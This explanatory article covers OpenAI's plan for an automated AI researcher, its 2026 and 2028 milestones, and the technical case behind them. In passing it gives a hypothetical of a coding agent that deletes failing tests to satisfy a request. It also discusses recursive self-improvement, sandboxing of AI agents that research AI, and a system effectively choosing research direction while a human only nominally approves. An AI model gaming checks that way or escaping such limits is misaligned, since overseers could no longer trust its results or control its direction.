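# OpenAI's plan to build a fully automated AI researcher, its "North Star"

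## What OpenAI announced in March 2026

OpenAI is trying to build an AI system that can work through a large research problem without a person guiding each step. In March 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the plan to Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, who reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company had made this system its "North Star" for the next few years. The system would draw on several existing lines of work, including models that reason in steps, software agents that act on a computer, and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI aims to have a "research intern" that handles limited tasks by September 2026 and the full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

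Heaven says the problems OpenAI has in mind include new proofs and conjectures in mathematics and physics, questions in biology and chemistry, and even business and policy dilemmas. In theory the system could work on anything that a person can put into text, code or a whiteboard sketch, and OpenAI expects it to cope with problems that are too large or complex for people. Answers are much easier to check in some of these fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a tax policy that way before trying it. This difference affects how such systems learn. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published that September, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

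Pachocki describes the finished system as "a whole research lab in a data center". Programs would do most of the work that people do in an ordinary laboratory, such as reading the literature, proposing and running experiments, and arguing over the results, at whatever scale the computers allow. People would stay in charge and set the goals. A model that loses track of its work after an hour cannot run a project, however good its individual answers are, but Pachocki told Heaven that OpenAI was getting close to models that can work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

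Pachocki's opinion carries weight because, as chief scientist, he sets OpenAI's long-term research goals. Before that, he played a key part in developing GPT-4, released in 2023, and the reasoning models that followed in 2024. In an August 2025 talk, *Automating Discovery*, Pachocki (2025) said he had long been reluctant to push OpenAI's research quickly into the use of tools and interfaces, because he thought there was still so much to gain from improving the models' core intelligence in isolated settings. He added that it was not clear whether this had been the right path. By the time of the talk, he thought the models were clever enough that further progress, and even measuring it, required them to interact with the world, and the automated AI researcher follows from that change of mind.

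### A goal that was already public

OpenAI uses "North Star" in the usual sense of a guiding goal, not as the codename of a model or secret project. Pachocki's September essay lists "three north stars": building an automated AI researcher while keeping people involved in the process, delivering the scientific and economic benefits of intelligent machines, and giving everyone a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). The list suggests that OpenAI has more than one main aim, although Pachocki calls the first by far the most urgent.

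OpenAI had discussed the goal publicly before March. In the August 2025 talk, Pachocki named the automation of research and discovery as the "big goal". A month later, he and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed an automated researcher on a podcast from the investment firm a16z. The episode's page, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), describes it as the company's "bigger bet". Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. In the transcript (OpenAI, 2025), Altman calls the project "the core thrust of our research program". Pachocki said that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. The Decoder's article *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* treated the presentation as the company's first official research timeline. The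 Information, in its coverage of the livestream, called AI that does research to improve itself a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

The March interview was entirely about the research plan. In October, the plan had shared an hour with a new corporate structure, a product strategy and some $1.4 trillion of commitments to computing infrastructure, and a large share of the audience's questions were about the fate of an older chatbot model. When OpenAI first gave the dates, Pachocki introduced them as an answer to the fairly narrow question of how AI would change the company's own work, and the interns were meant to speed up OpenAI's own researchers. Five months later, OpenAI described the project as also including biology, business and public policy.

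### The technology behind the plan

All of this builds on language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate how probable each possible next fragment is. The model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce whole sentences. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". It learns to do this through training, which repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, making the model's predictions a little better at each step. No engineer writes the rules behind those predictions. This is what Pachocki means when he calls AI "grown more than designed", and why the people who build these systems cannot fully explain them.

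A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem before answering. Asked whether 391 is a prime number, an ordinary language model may simply reply yes or no. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, called the chain of thought, in which it tries dividing by 7, 11, 13 and 17, and finds that 17 times 23 is 391. It then answers that the number is not prime. In training, the developer rewards correct final answers, and the model learns whatever ways of working lead to them. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought itself, because it wants the text to remain useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

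A coding agent lets a model run experiments. Software around the model executes the code it writes, feeds the outcome back to it as text, and lets it continue until the task is finished. Pachocki regards Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a very early version of the AI researcher. Heaven's article dates Codex's release to January 2026, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) dates it to April 2025. The release around the time of the interview was a desktop app for managing several agents at once, which Nolan (2026) reported on 2 February in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*.

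To show what Codex could do, OpenAI had it build a three-dimensional racing game with eight tracks. Codex wrote the program, generated the images, and tested its work by playing the game, using more than seven million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI describes this as independent work from a single initial prompt, but explains on the same page that it kept re-prompting Codex with instructions drawn at random from a list of ten, such as an order to play the game, find missing features and add them. Nobody steered the details, but Codex relied on these prompts to keep going. The initial prompt was also a long and exact specification, down to how many tenths of a second each speed boost should last, whereas research seldom starts from anything so definite.

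In the racing-game example, Codex acted in turn as designer, programmer and tester. A multi-agent system divides such roles among several agents that run at the same time and pass work to one another. In a research project, one agent might search the literature while another runs an experiment and a third checks the analysis for mistakes. The Codex app already offers a simple form of this, in which each agent works on its own copy of the code so that their changes don't conflict. The system OpenAI plans for 2028 is multi-agent, which is why it is compared to a laboratory rather than a single scientist.

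Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend and act on acceptable values, matters more as such a system does more work unsupervised. If a researcher tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests that fail, it has satisfied the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. Pachocki distinguishes two parts of the problem. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it, which includes working out what that person actually wants. The deeper part, value alignment, is whether the AI holds to general principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training, as often happens in research.

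Recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term used throughout the debate, is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors. If a model found a cheaper way to train models, its developer could use the savings to train a stronger successor, which might find the next improvement sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" refers only to the circular structure of the process, and no single program has to rewrite itself. According to the same paper, such a loop could lead to an "explosive" transition from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, particularly if it ran without people over a wide range of abilities.

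*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims that are often confused: that AI can assist research, that better AI reinforces this assistance, and that the research process can become autonomous enough to sustain the loop. Evidence for the first does not establish the others. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model's proposals with automatic testing, has improved computing procedures that matter for AI development. This supports the first claim, but it is not an example of AI research running by itself.

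### Research on AI and research in general

OpenAI's term "AI researcher" can mean an AI that does research of any sort or an AI that does research on AI, and the company has used it in ways that suggest both. The list of fields in Heaven's article suggests the broad meaning. In the October livestream, Pachocki moved between the two, first describing the acceleration of science as the purpose of OpenAI's entire research programme and then turning to systems that speed up the development of later AI systems. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) separated them more clearly. It lists the automated AI researcher as one goal and the acceleration of science and the economy as another.

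The two projects need much the same abilities but have different consequences. An AI system that proves a theorem in geometry adds to mathematics but usually doesn't change the system itself. If it discovers a better training method, the next system will be more capable, and perhaps better at finding training methods. Only research on AI improves AI this directly. For that reason, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper about automated science as a whole, treats AI research on AI as a special case with its own risks. It recommends keeping such agents in closed computing environments, with no web access and no means of acquiring more computing power.

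The practical obstacles also differ. Much of AI research takes place entirely on computers, where an experiment is a training run that an agent can start by executing code, whereas testing a biologist's hypothesis eventually requires cells and instruments. Pachocki said in his August 2025 talk that robotics would eventually become extremely important for this reason. He was in effect admitting that a laboratory inside a data centre can do much more of the work in some sciences than in others.

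When the two aims compete for effort, OpenAI has put research on AI first. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but is not prioritizing this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. This September remark suggests that, for now, the automated AI researcher is mainly meant to do OpenAI's own work, rather than to cure diseases and prove theorems, as the March interview alone might have led readers to expect.

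### Where opinions divide

In March, Pachocki believed that OpenAI already had most of what it needed to build such a system. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection with OpenAI, is impressed by coding agents but considers it an open question whether their success will carry over to other areas of science. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, would instead aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, which they consider safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself. Pachocki directs one of the largest efforts to automate the work of AI laboratories, but he hopes that laboratories will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

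OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built its research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Whether the system deserves the name depends on what it can finish without help. Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that reducing the effort at one stage of research does not necessarily shorten the whole development cycle. Pachocki believes that automating AI research is easier than doing it in a way that keeps people involved.

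## The two milestones and how OpenAI has defined them

OpenAI has kept the same dates for its two milestones since announcing them in October 2025, but it has changed their descriptions a good deal. A system could now meet one version of a milestone while missing another.

### From an aim to two dates

A month before the announcement, OpenAI had a goal and a rough measure of progress but had not yet published a timetable. On the a16z podcast of 25 September 2025, Pachocki and colleagues described the goal as an "automated researcher", meaning "automating the discovery of new ideas". They often thought about automating their own machine learning work, but that could become "a little bit self-referential", so they also had other sciences in mind. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is how long a model can reason productively. They put it at one to five hours and wanted to extend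 it by improving the models' planning and memory.

In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (28 October 2025), Pachocki divided the aim into two steps. The first was "quite capable AI research interns" that would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" and use a great deal of computing power. The second was a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman then restated both more loosely, as an "intern-level" research assistant and a "legitimate AI researcher", and said OpenAI thought them plausible by the target dates. His only comment on the choice of March 2028 was that it fell about five years after the launch of GPT-4.

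Pachocki first described the intern by its effect on people, so an intern that completed every task without saving anyone time would not have met his description.

He also measured time slightly differently than on the podcast. In the livestream, he rated models by how long people would need for the same task. He put this at about five hours, because the models matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. The podcast figure was how long the model itself could keep reasoning. The two measures can differ greatly. A model may need ten minutes for work that takes a person a day, or it may spend two days waiting for an experiment that somebody could have set up in half an hour. OpenAI's later statements sometimes use one measure and sometimes the other, so "a few days" could refer to either.

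Altman summarised the plan the next day in a post on X, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. The post describes an automated intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI), followed by a "true automated AI researcher". Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it because the possible effects were so large.

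Altman did not specify how the GPUs would be used. They might all run one system working on a single question, and Pachocki said in the livestream that using entire data centres should be acceptable for problems such as scientific breakthroughs. They might equally run many interns, each working on something small for a different employee. OpenAI did not repeat the number of GPUs in its June 2026 plan or its September 2026 report.

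Some press coverage made broader claims about both systems than OpenAI had. Pachocki had spoken of "larger" projects, but Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the 2028 system would handle "entire research projects". The Decoder described the intern as a way to speed up human scientific research in general, whereas Pachocki had introduced it as help for OpenAI's own staff.

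### Why OpenAI gave dates instead of defining AGI

During the livestream, a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki replied that people would probably look back on these years as the period of transition. He said OpenAI had once imagined AGI as a single point in time, and had seen winning at chess or Go, using ordinary language and solving mathematical problems as obvious steps towards it. He now thought those feats mainly showed roughly how many years away AGI was. Intelligence seemed to him more like a curve, perhaps with many dimensions, on which AI systems pass the human level at different times for different abilities.

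Altman said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to announce a true automated AI researcher for March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. This approach has a good deal of merit, because people can see whether a company has built a system that does a particular job by a particular month. If the company promises AGI without defining it, it can declare success or postpone it almost at will.

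That advantage depends on the second half of Altman's sentence, and OpenAI has done less about that half. The livestream defined the researcher in about one clause. In the spring of 2026, the host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki how he would know when the intern had arrived, and whether he looked at a particular workflow. According to The Transcript Desk's copyedited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki explained how an intern differs from a full researcher but named no test that the intern would have to pass. When OpenAI reported on its progress in September 2026, Willison joked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was the company's "new AGI" and noted that the report didn't even spell out the abbreviation. He has a point, because a new term can become as overloaded as the old one.

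Defining the goal as a job also suits systems with uneven abilities. Pachocki told Heaven in March that even by 2028 he did not expect systems as smart as people in all ways. This is consistent with the plan, because a system can be worse than people at many things and still do most of the work in an AI laboratory. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that to become very useful or very dangerous, AI needs only to surpass "enough" human capabilities. The 2028 date is therefore not a forecast of AGI in the strict sense, a machine that equals people at everything. Even so, Pachocki described the company's current phase in the spring podcast as "essentially starting to deploy AGI", only months after Altman had called the term overloaded.

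### How the descriptions changed in 2026

Heaven's article in March described the intern as a system for "a small number of specific research problems". Pachocki drew his clearest distinction between the intern and the automated researcher in the spring podcast, based on how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. A researcher might tell an intern, "I have this specific idea on how to improve the models", or ask it to run an evaluation differently. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to handle "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment", though he thought OpenAI might get there eventually. Larger work would still need a person with an overall vision who could recognise which pieces fitted together.

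In June, Altman and Pachocki described the second milestone differently. Their "internal belief" was that by March 2028 "a significant fraction of our research" might be done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". In the same document, they proposed an international body able to slow AI development and stressed that the automated researcher should remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people".

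On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the first milestone in writing and announced that the company had reached it. A research intern is a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning (the method behind all of these models) and alignment.

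| Statement | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki in the livestream, October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using much computing power | Delivers larger projects autonomously; "fully automated" |
| Altman's post, October 2025 | "Automated", on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | "True automated AI researcher" |
| Heaven's article, March 2026 | Takes on "a small number of specific research problems" | Multi-agent system for problems too large or complex for people |
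| Pachocki in The Transcript Desk, spring 2026 | Carries out specific technical ideas | Works autonomously for longer, from less specific instructions |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | No description | AI does "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its staff |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Carries out "well-defined" tasks "under human direction", some worth a few days of a skilled person's time | Works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment |

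OpenAI first defined the intern as something that speeds researchers up, and later as something that can carry out certain tasks. The September report states that agents seem to be "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but as a general impression among staff, not as part of the definition. The later definition is easier to meet, since a tool can complete tasks without making the whole laboratory faster. It is also easier to check, because an outsider with access to the records could count completed tasks, whereas nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without agents. But the requirement that the tasks be worth a few days of a skilled person's time is more definite than anything Pachocki had said about the intern in October.

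"Under human direction" is the weakest part of the definition. It could describe a system that takes a page of instructions and returns results three days later, or one that somebody has to correct every hour. Most people would call only the first an automated intern, but OpenAI's definition sets no limit on how often a person can correct or redirect the agent.

The second milestone changed more. Pachocki's October description covers what a system can do, while the June description covers how OpenAI divides its work. Thousands of interns could do a significant fraction of the company's research, one small task at a time, without any of them delivering a large project. Conversely, OpenAI might build a system that can deliver a large project but is so expensive that people still do nearly all the research. Altman and Pachocki also don't define the fraction. Measuring it in hours of work, experiments,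 lines of code or important results would give very different figures, since agents can generate code and experiments far faster than anyone can find a good use for them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has also retreated from full automation. The phrase "fully automated" appears in neither the June plan nor the September report. Altman and Pachocki write in June that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but they are talking about society as a whole, not only research. Pachocki had already said in the livestream that humans would still set the high-level goals and choose which pursuits to chase. "Fully automated" may therefore always have meant that a machine does everything between receiving the goal and delivering the result. That is compatible with "under human supervision" if the supervisor is like a professor who sees a junior colleague's work every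 few months, but not if the supervisor has to approve each experiment. On balance, the later statements look like a change of emphasis rather than a smaller ambition, but the October version is the better standard for judging whether OpenAI meets its 2028 goal because it is more demanding.

Even the word "project" no longer clearly separates the milestones. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that today's reasoning models can already "carry out research projects". The October definition still goes further by requiring larger projects and autonomous delivery, but OpenAI has not quantified either.

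### The definitions applied to three cases

Suppose a training run crashes and an engineer asks an agent to restart it. The agent reads the error logs, traces the crash to a damaged file of training data, removes the file, and restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model. It then checks that the results continue as before. This task is well defined, and anyone can see whether the repair worked, so it fits the September definition of an intern's work as long as a repair counts as research. OpenAI would probably count it, because its report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, and lists catching bugs among the steps of the research process. The task fits the description in Heaven's article less well, because a crashed run isn't really a "research problem".

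Agents could already do some of this less than a week after OpenAI announced its deadline. A thread that Kellogg published on 30 October 2025 includes a post by a developer called xjdr, who wrote that Codex now ran most of their experiments. The post shows Codex managing 16 runs in parallel and reporting that two had crashed and why. A repair of this sort is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI has reached the intern milestone, since that would mean it got there eleven months early. OpenAI's agents have since become fairly dependable at the related job of checking training runs, with a 79% success rate according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

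A run can also fail without crashing, when it finishes but the new method turns out no better than the old one. The agent then has to decide whether the code or the idea is wrong. On the a16z podcast, Pachocki and colleagues recalled bugs that sat in their software for months and silently invalidated experiments, and said that finding one could be a meaningful breakthrough for a research programme. "Fix the run" is no longer a well-defined task in such cases, because it requires research judgement, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and to tell what the results mean. An intern might find the bug, but none of OpenAI's definitions requires it to. Fixing either kind of failure would not satisfy the October description of the 2028 researcher, although both kinds of repair would add to the "significant fraction" of June.

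The second case is closer to what most people would expect of an intern. A researcher wants to compare four schedules for the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is during training. The researcher tells the agent to run each schedule three times at each of three model sizes, which makes 36 runs, and to report which schedule works best at each size. Given three days, the agent writes the code, starts the runs, repeats any that crash, and analyses the results.

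This satisfies the intern milestone in nearly every version, because the work is specific and a person directed it. Pachocki described something similar in the March interview. According to The Decoder, he said AI could do over a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week to code. Altman's hundreds of thousands of GPUs are far more than 36 small runs would need, but presumably he meant the whole fleet. The October version would also require the report to save the researcher time, and it might not if checking the agent's code took as long as writing it.

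Any claim about multi-day tasks should distinguish computing time from the time a skilled person would spend working. If the computers need three days but a skilled person would have spent only four hours preparing the runs and reading the results, the agent has done four hours of human work. It has shown that it can keep track of a task for three days, which matters to Pachocki's distinction between intern and researcher, but it has not done a task that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". For the task to meet that part of the September definition, the coding and analysis would have to take a person much longer.

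The comparison also falls short of the larger research projects that Pachocki promised for 2028, because the researcher had already chosen the question, the method and the number of repetitions. If every schedule failed for the largest model on the second day, a good intern would report this and ask what to do, while an automated researcher should work out why, design a different comparison and carry on, perhaps for weeks. In March, Pachocki did not yet trust AI with that much design. He told Heaven that he would not "let it take the reins and design the whole thing".

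Choosing next year's research direction is the hardest case to place. A laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power and must divide it among, say, training a larger model, teaching models to work on longer tasks, and developing a new form of memory that may not work. Pachocki said on the spring podcast that OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods it considers most scalable, even when many smaller projects could make good use of the same machines. Before giving a method priority, he asks whether OpenAI understands it, whether it will keep working at a larger scale, and whether later research can build on it. It may take a year to learn whether the answers were right.

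None of OpenAI's descriptions requires an intern to choose a research direction. The statements about the 2028 researcher differ on this. Pachocki said in October that people would keep choosing which pursuits to chase, and in June he and Altman wrote that setting direction and "deciding what is worth doing" were roles for people. The September report says staff are "still" setting research priorities, which describes only the present. Going by these passages, a system that never chose a direction could qualify as an automated AI researcher.

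But Pachocki also expects the researcher to need less specific instructions than the intern, and a vague enough instruction leaves the choice of direction to the system. To respond usefully to "Go solve alignment", a system would have to decide which approaches to try, how much computing power to give each and when to abandon one, as a research director does when planning the coming year. OpenAI reserves the goal for people, and an autonomous researcher would presumably plan how to reach it, but OpenAI has not said where the goal ends and the plan begins. If the system proposed the whole research programme and a manager quickly approved it, OpenAI could truthfully report that a person had set the direction, even though the system had made nearly all the choices.

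## OpenAI's case that present methods lead to an automated researcher

OpenAI argues that it can build the system it has promised for 2028 by improving its present methods and giving them more computing power, without a new kind of AI. Better models can work coherently for longer, and training them to reason extends this further. Coding agents already do a good deal of work people hand to them, and an agent that can write and run code can attempt any problem someone can state in text or code. Many such agents working together could then carry out a whole research programme.

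Pachocki sees this as continuing a pattern that OpenAI noticed around 2017, when several of its projects kept improving as it gave them more computing power. *An Alien Mind* describes new algorithms largely as discoveries along the path of scaling, and automated AI research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". On this view, nobody has to know in advance which invention will complete the automated researcher. The steps of the argument are not equally well supported, though, and the last assumes much more than the others.

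### Why better models can work for longer

In the March interview, Pachocki gave the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as an example of a general improvement that let a model work coherently for longer. Language models start out by learning only to predict text, but some text is very hard to predict without keeping track of what came before. If a program sets up a list of prices on its first page and uses it on its tenth, a model predicting the tenth page needs to have kept track of what the list contains and what the program is for. A model that does this better will contradict its own earlier work less often, which matters more in long tasks because errors accumulate.

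Developers call this first stage of training pretraining, and they measure its success by testing the model on text that it has not seen. A common measure is log-perplexity, also known as loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ is the same for the second, and so on. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

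Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The essay, published in November, gave OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures for the first time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These gains are larger than they look because much of any text is easy to predict, so a model that is already good has to improve on the difficult parts.

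OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, it would take under five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper edge of a range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities". The later trend covers less than a year, which is a weak basis for extending it that far. Still, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reasonably takes the data as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement.

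The measurements have weaknesses. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures measure how well models predict code and may not apply equally to other text, such as biology papers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a related worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, it is hard to use the curve to estimate when an automated researcher will arrive.

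Mowshowitz also notices in the data that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, which complicates the argument. Yet OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time. He concludes that nearly all of the progress came from what OpenAI did to the models after pretraining, above all teaching them to reason.

### How reasoning training extends the work

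Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and has no effect on pretraining loss.

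OpenAI has not published its full training method. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that it combines reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with further training on high-quality examples. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose it attempts a mathematics question with a known numerical answer eight times and gets it right twice. A program scores each right attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two right attempts more probable, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the choices in the six wrong attempts slightly less probable, because they scored 0.25 below it. This process repeats over a very large number of problems.

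This procedure scores only the final answer, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. If the model succeeds more often when it notices a mistake and goes back than when it carries on, backtracking becomes more common. The same process can make the model split problems into smaller parts more often. Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, discussed it on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to the episode's summary, backtracking and self-correction emerged when the model had more time to think, and developers had previously found these abilities difficult to produce in language models.

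The example of the eight attempts also explains why pretraining still matters. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A better pretrained model solves harder problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning can train it on those successes. This fits Pachocki's view that later methods harness an intelligence that is already there. The renewed progress in pretraining since early 2026 should therefore make reasoning training more productive, which is probably the best reason to expect the two kinds of progress together to achieve more than either did alone.

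Once a model can reason in steps, its developer can also improve its answers by letting it write more steps. OpenAI tested o1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The share of questions that o1 got right on its first try rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used for each answer. OpenAI plotted the computation in both charts on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation, not just adding to it. That is expensive, but a company with large data centres could choose to use far more computation on one important research question than it ever would on an ordinary chat.

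The computation used for reasoning training could grow very quickly at first because it started from so little. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything afterwards. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more into the later stage because it gave better returns. At a ratio of 100 to 1, increasing the later stage tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two stages are equal, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. So the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-off, and OpenAI can't count on repeating it with such a small increase in total computation.

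Outside measurements also indicate that this growth had a large effect. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines results from many tests. Scores for OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Scores for Anthropic's best models sped up similarly about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause. If so, reasoning training produces a large gain wherever a laboratory does it at scale, but each laboratory's rate of improvement has doubled only once so far.

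### From code to other kinds of research

Software was the obvious place to use these methods on longer tasks, because a computer can grade much of the work by running tests. An agent can run the tests as often as needed. When one fails, the agent can use the error message to look for the cause, so a mistake need not ruin the rest of the task.

Pachocki was slow to adopt coding agents. Until about a year before the March interview, he typed his code by hand in the text editor Vim, without autocomplete. He was "very pedantic about my code", he said, according to The Decoder. He changed his mind when the newest models finished in a weekend experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, which he found "hard to argue with". He now hands such experiments to agents but still refuses to let them design a whole complex system. He also said the benefit of these tools varies with the person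 and the task.

His account is good evidence that agents could do some real research coding by early 2026, because he was reluctant to change his habits and knows what correct code for such an experiment looks like. But he chose which experiments to hand over, and his years of experience let him describe them precisely. He did not say how many experiments he handed over, how often the agents failed or how long he spent checking the results. As the head of research at the company that makes Codex, he also has an interest in its success. His refusal to let agents design everything is at least as informative, since it goes against that interest and concerns the ability that an automated researcher needs most.

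By September, OpenAI was reporting a much wider change, with its researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, contributing code faster and running more experiments. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, adds that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of it. Delegating work to agents had become part of ordinary research at OpenAI, although Udinmwen reports that agents still failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks in one area.

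The next step in OpenAI's argument is that what works for code will work in other fields. An agent that can run code can use almost anything that a computer can operate, including statistics packages, molecular simulations and proof checkers. It can also read papers and write reports, so OpenAI doesn't need a separate system for each science. When it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that the transformation of software engineering was "beginning to extend into scientific research" and other work on computers.

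However, an agent that can attempt a chemistry problem may still be unable to solve it, because the tools used for coding carry over to chemistry much more easily than the quick, reliable feedback does. A coding agent learns from a failed test within seconds that something is wrong. A simulation of a molecule may run without errors and still be wrong about the real molecule, and the agent may have no way to find out from inside the computer.

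### How many agents could carry out a research programme

Even a very good model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. A research project soon produces more than that in code, logs and notes. The racing game that OpenAI had Codex build took more than seven million tokens, far more than fits in such a model's context. Agents work around this limit by summarizing what they have done, saving details in files and looking them up when needed. This works well as long as the summaries keep what will matter later. If a summary omits that an agent changed a setting on the first day, the agent may misread its results on the third day.

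Dividing the work among several agents helps with this, because each agent needs only the material for its own part. A lead agent can keep the overall plan in its context while another reads two hundred papers and returns a one-page summary. Separate agents can also try different approaches at the same time. Suppose a single attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5% of the time. If 50 agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real chance is somewhat lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A person or program must also be able to recognise a correct solution among the 50.

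For example, a researcher might ask such a system whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data improves small language models. The lead agent would turn this into a testable hypothesis that a model trained on the filtered data will have a lower loss on new text than one trained on the unfiltered data with the same amount of computation. It would send one agent to look for earlier work and another to write the filter.

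The coding agent tests its filter on 20 pairs of documents with known answers. Two tests fail because the first version misses copies that differ only in punctuation, so the agent fixes the code. The lead agent then trains six small models, three on the original data and three on the filtered data, each from a different random starting point. It records the settings in a file and waits a day. The models trained on the original data have losses of 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, and those trained on the filtered data have losses of 2.96, 2.97 and 2.98. The average difference between the groups is 0.05, while models within each group differ by at most 0.02, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

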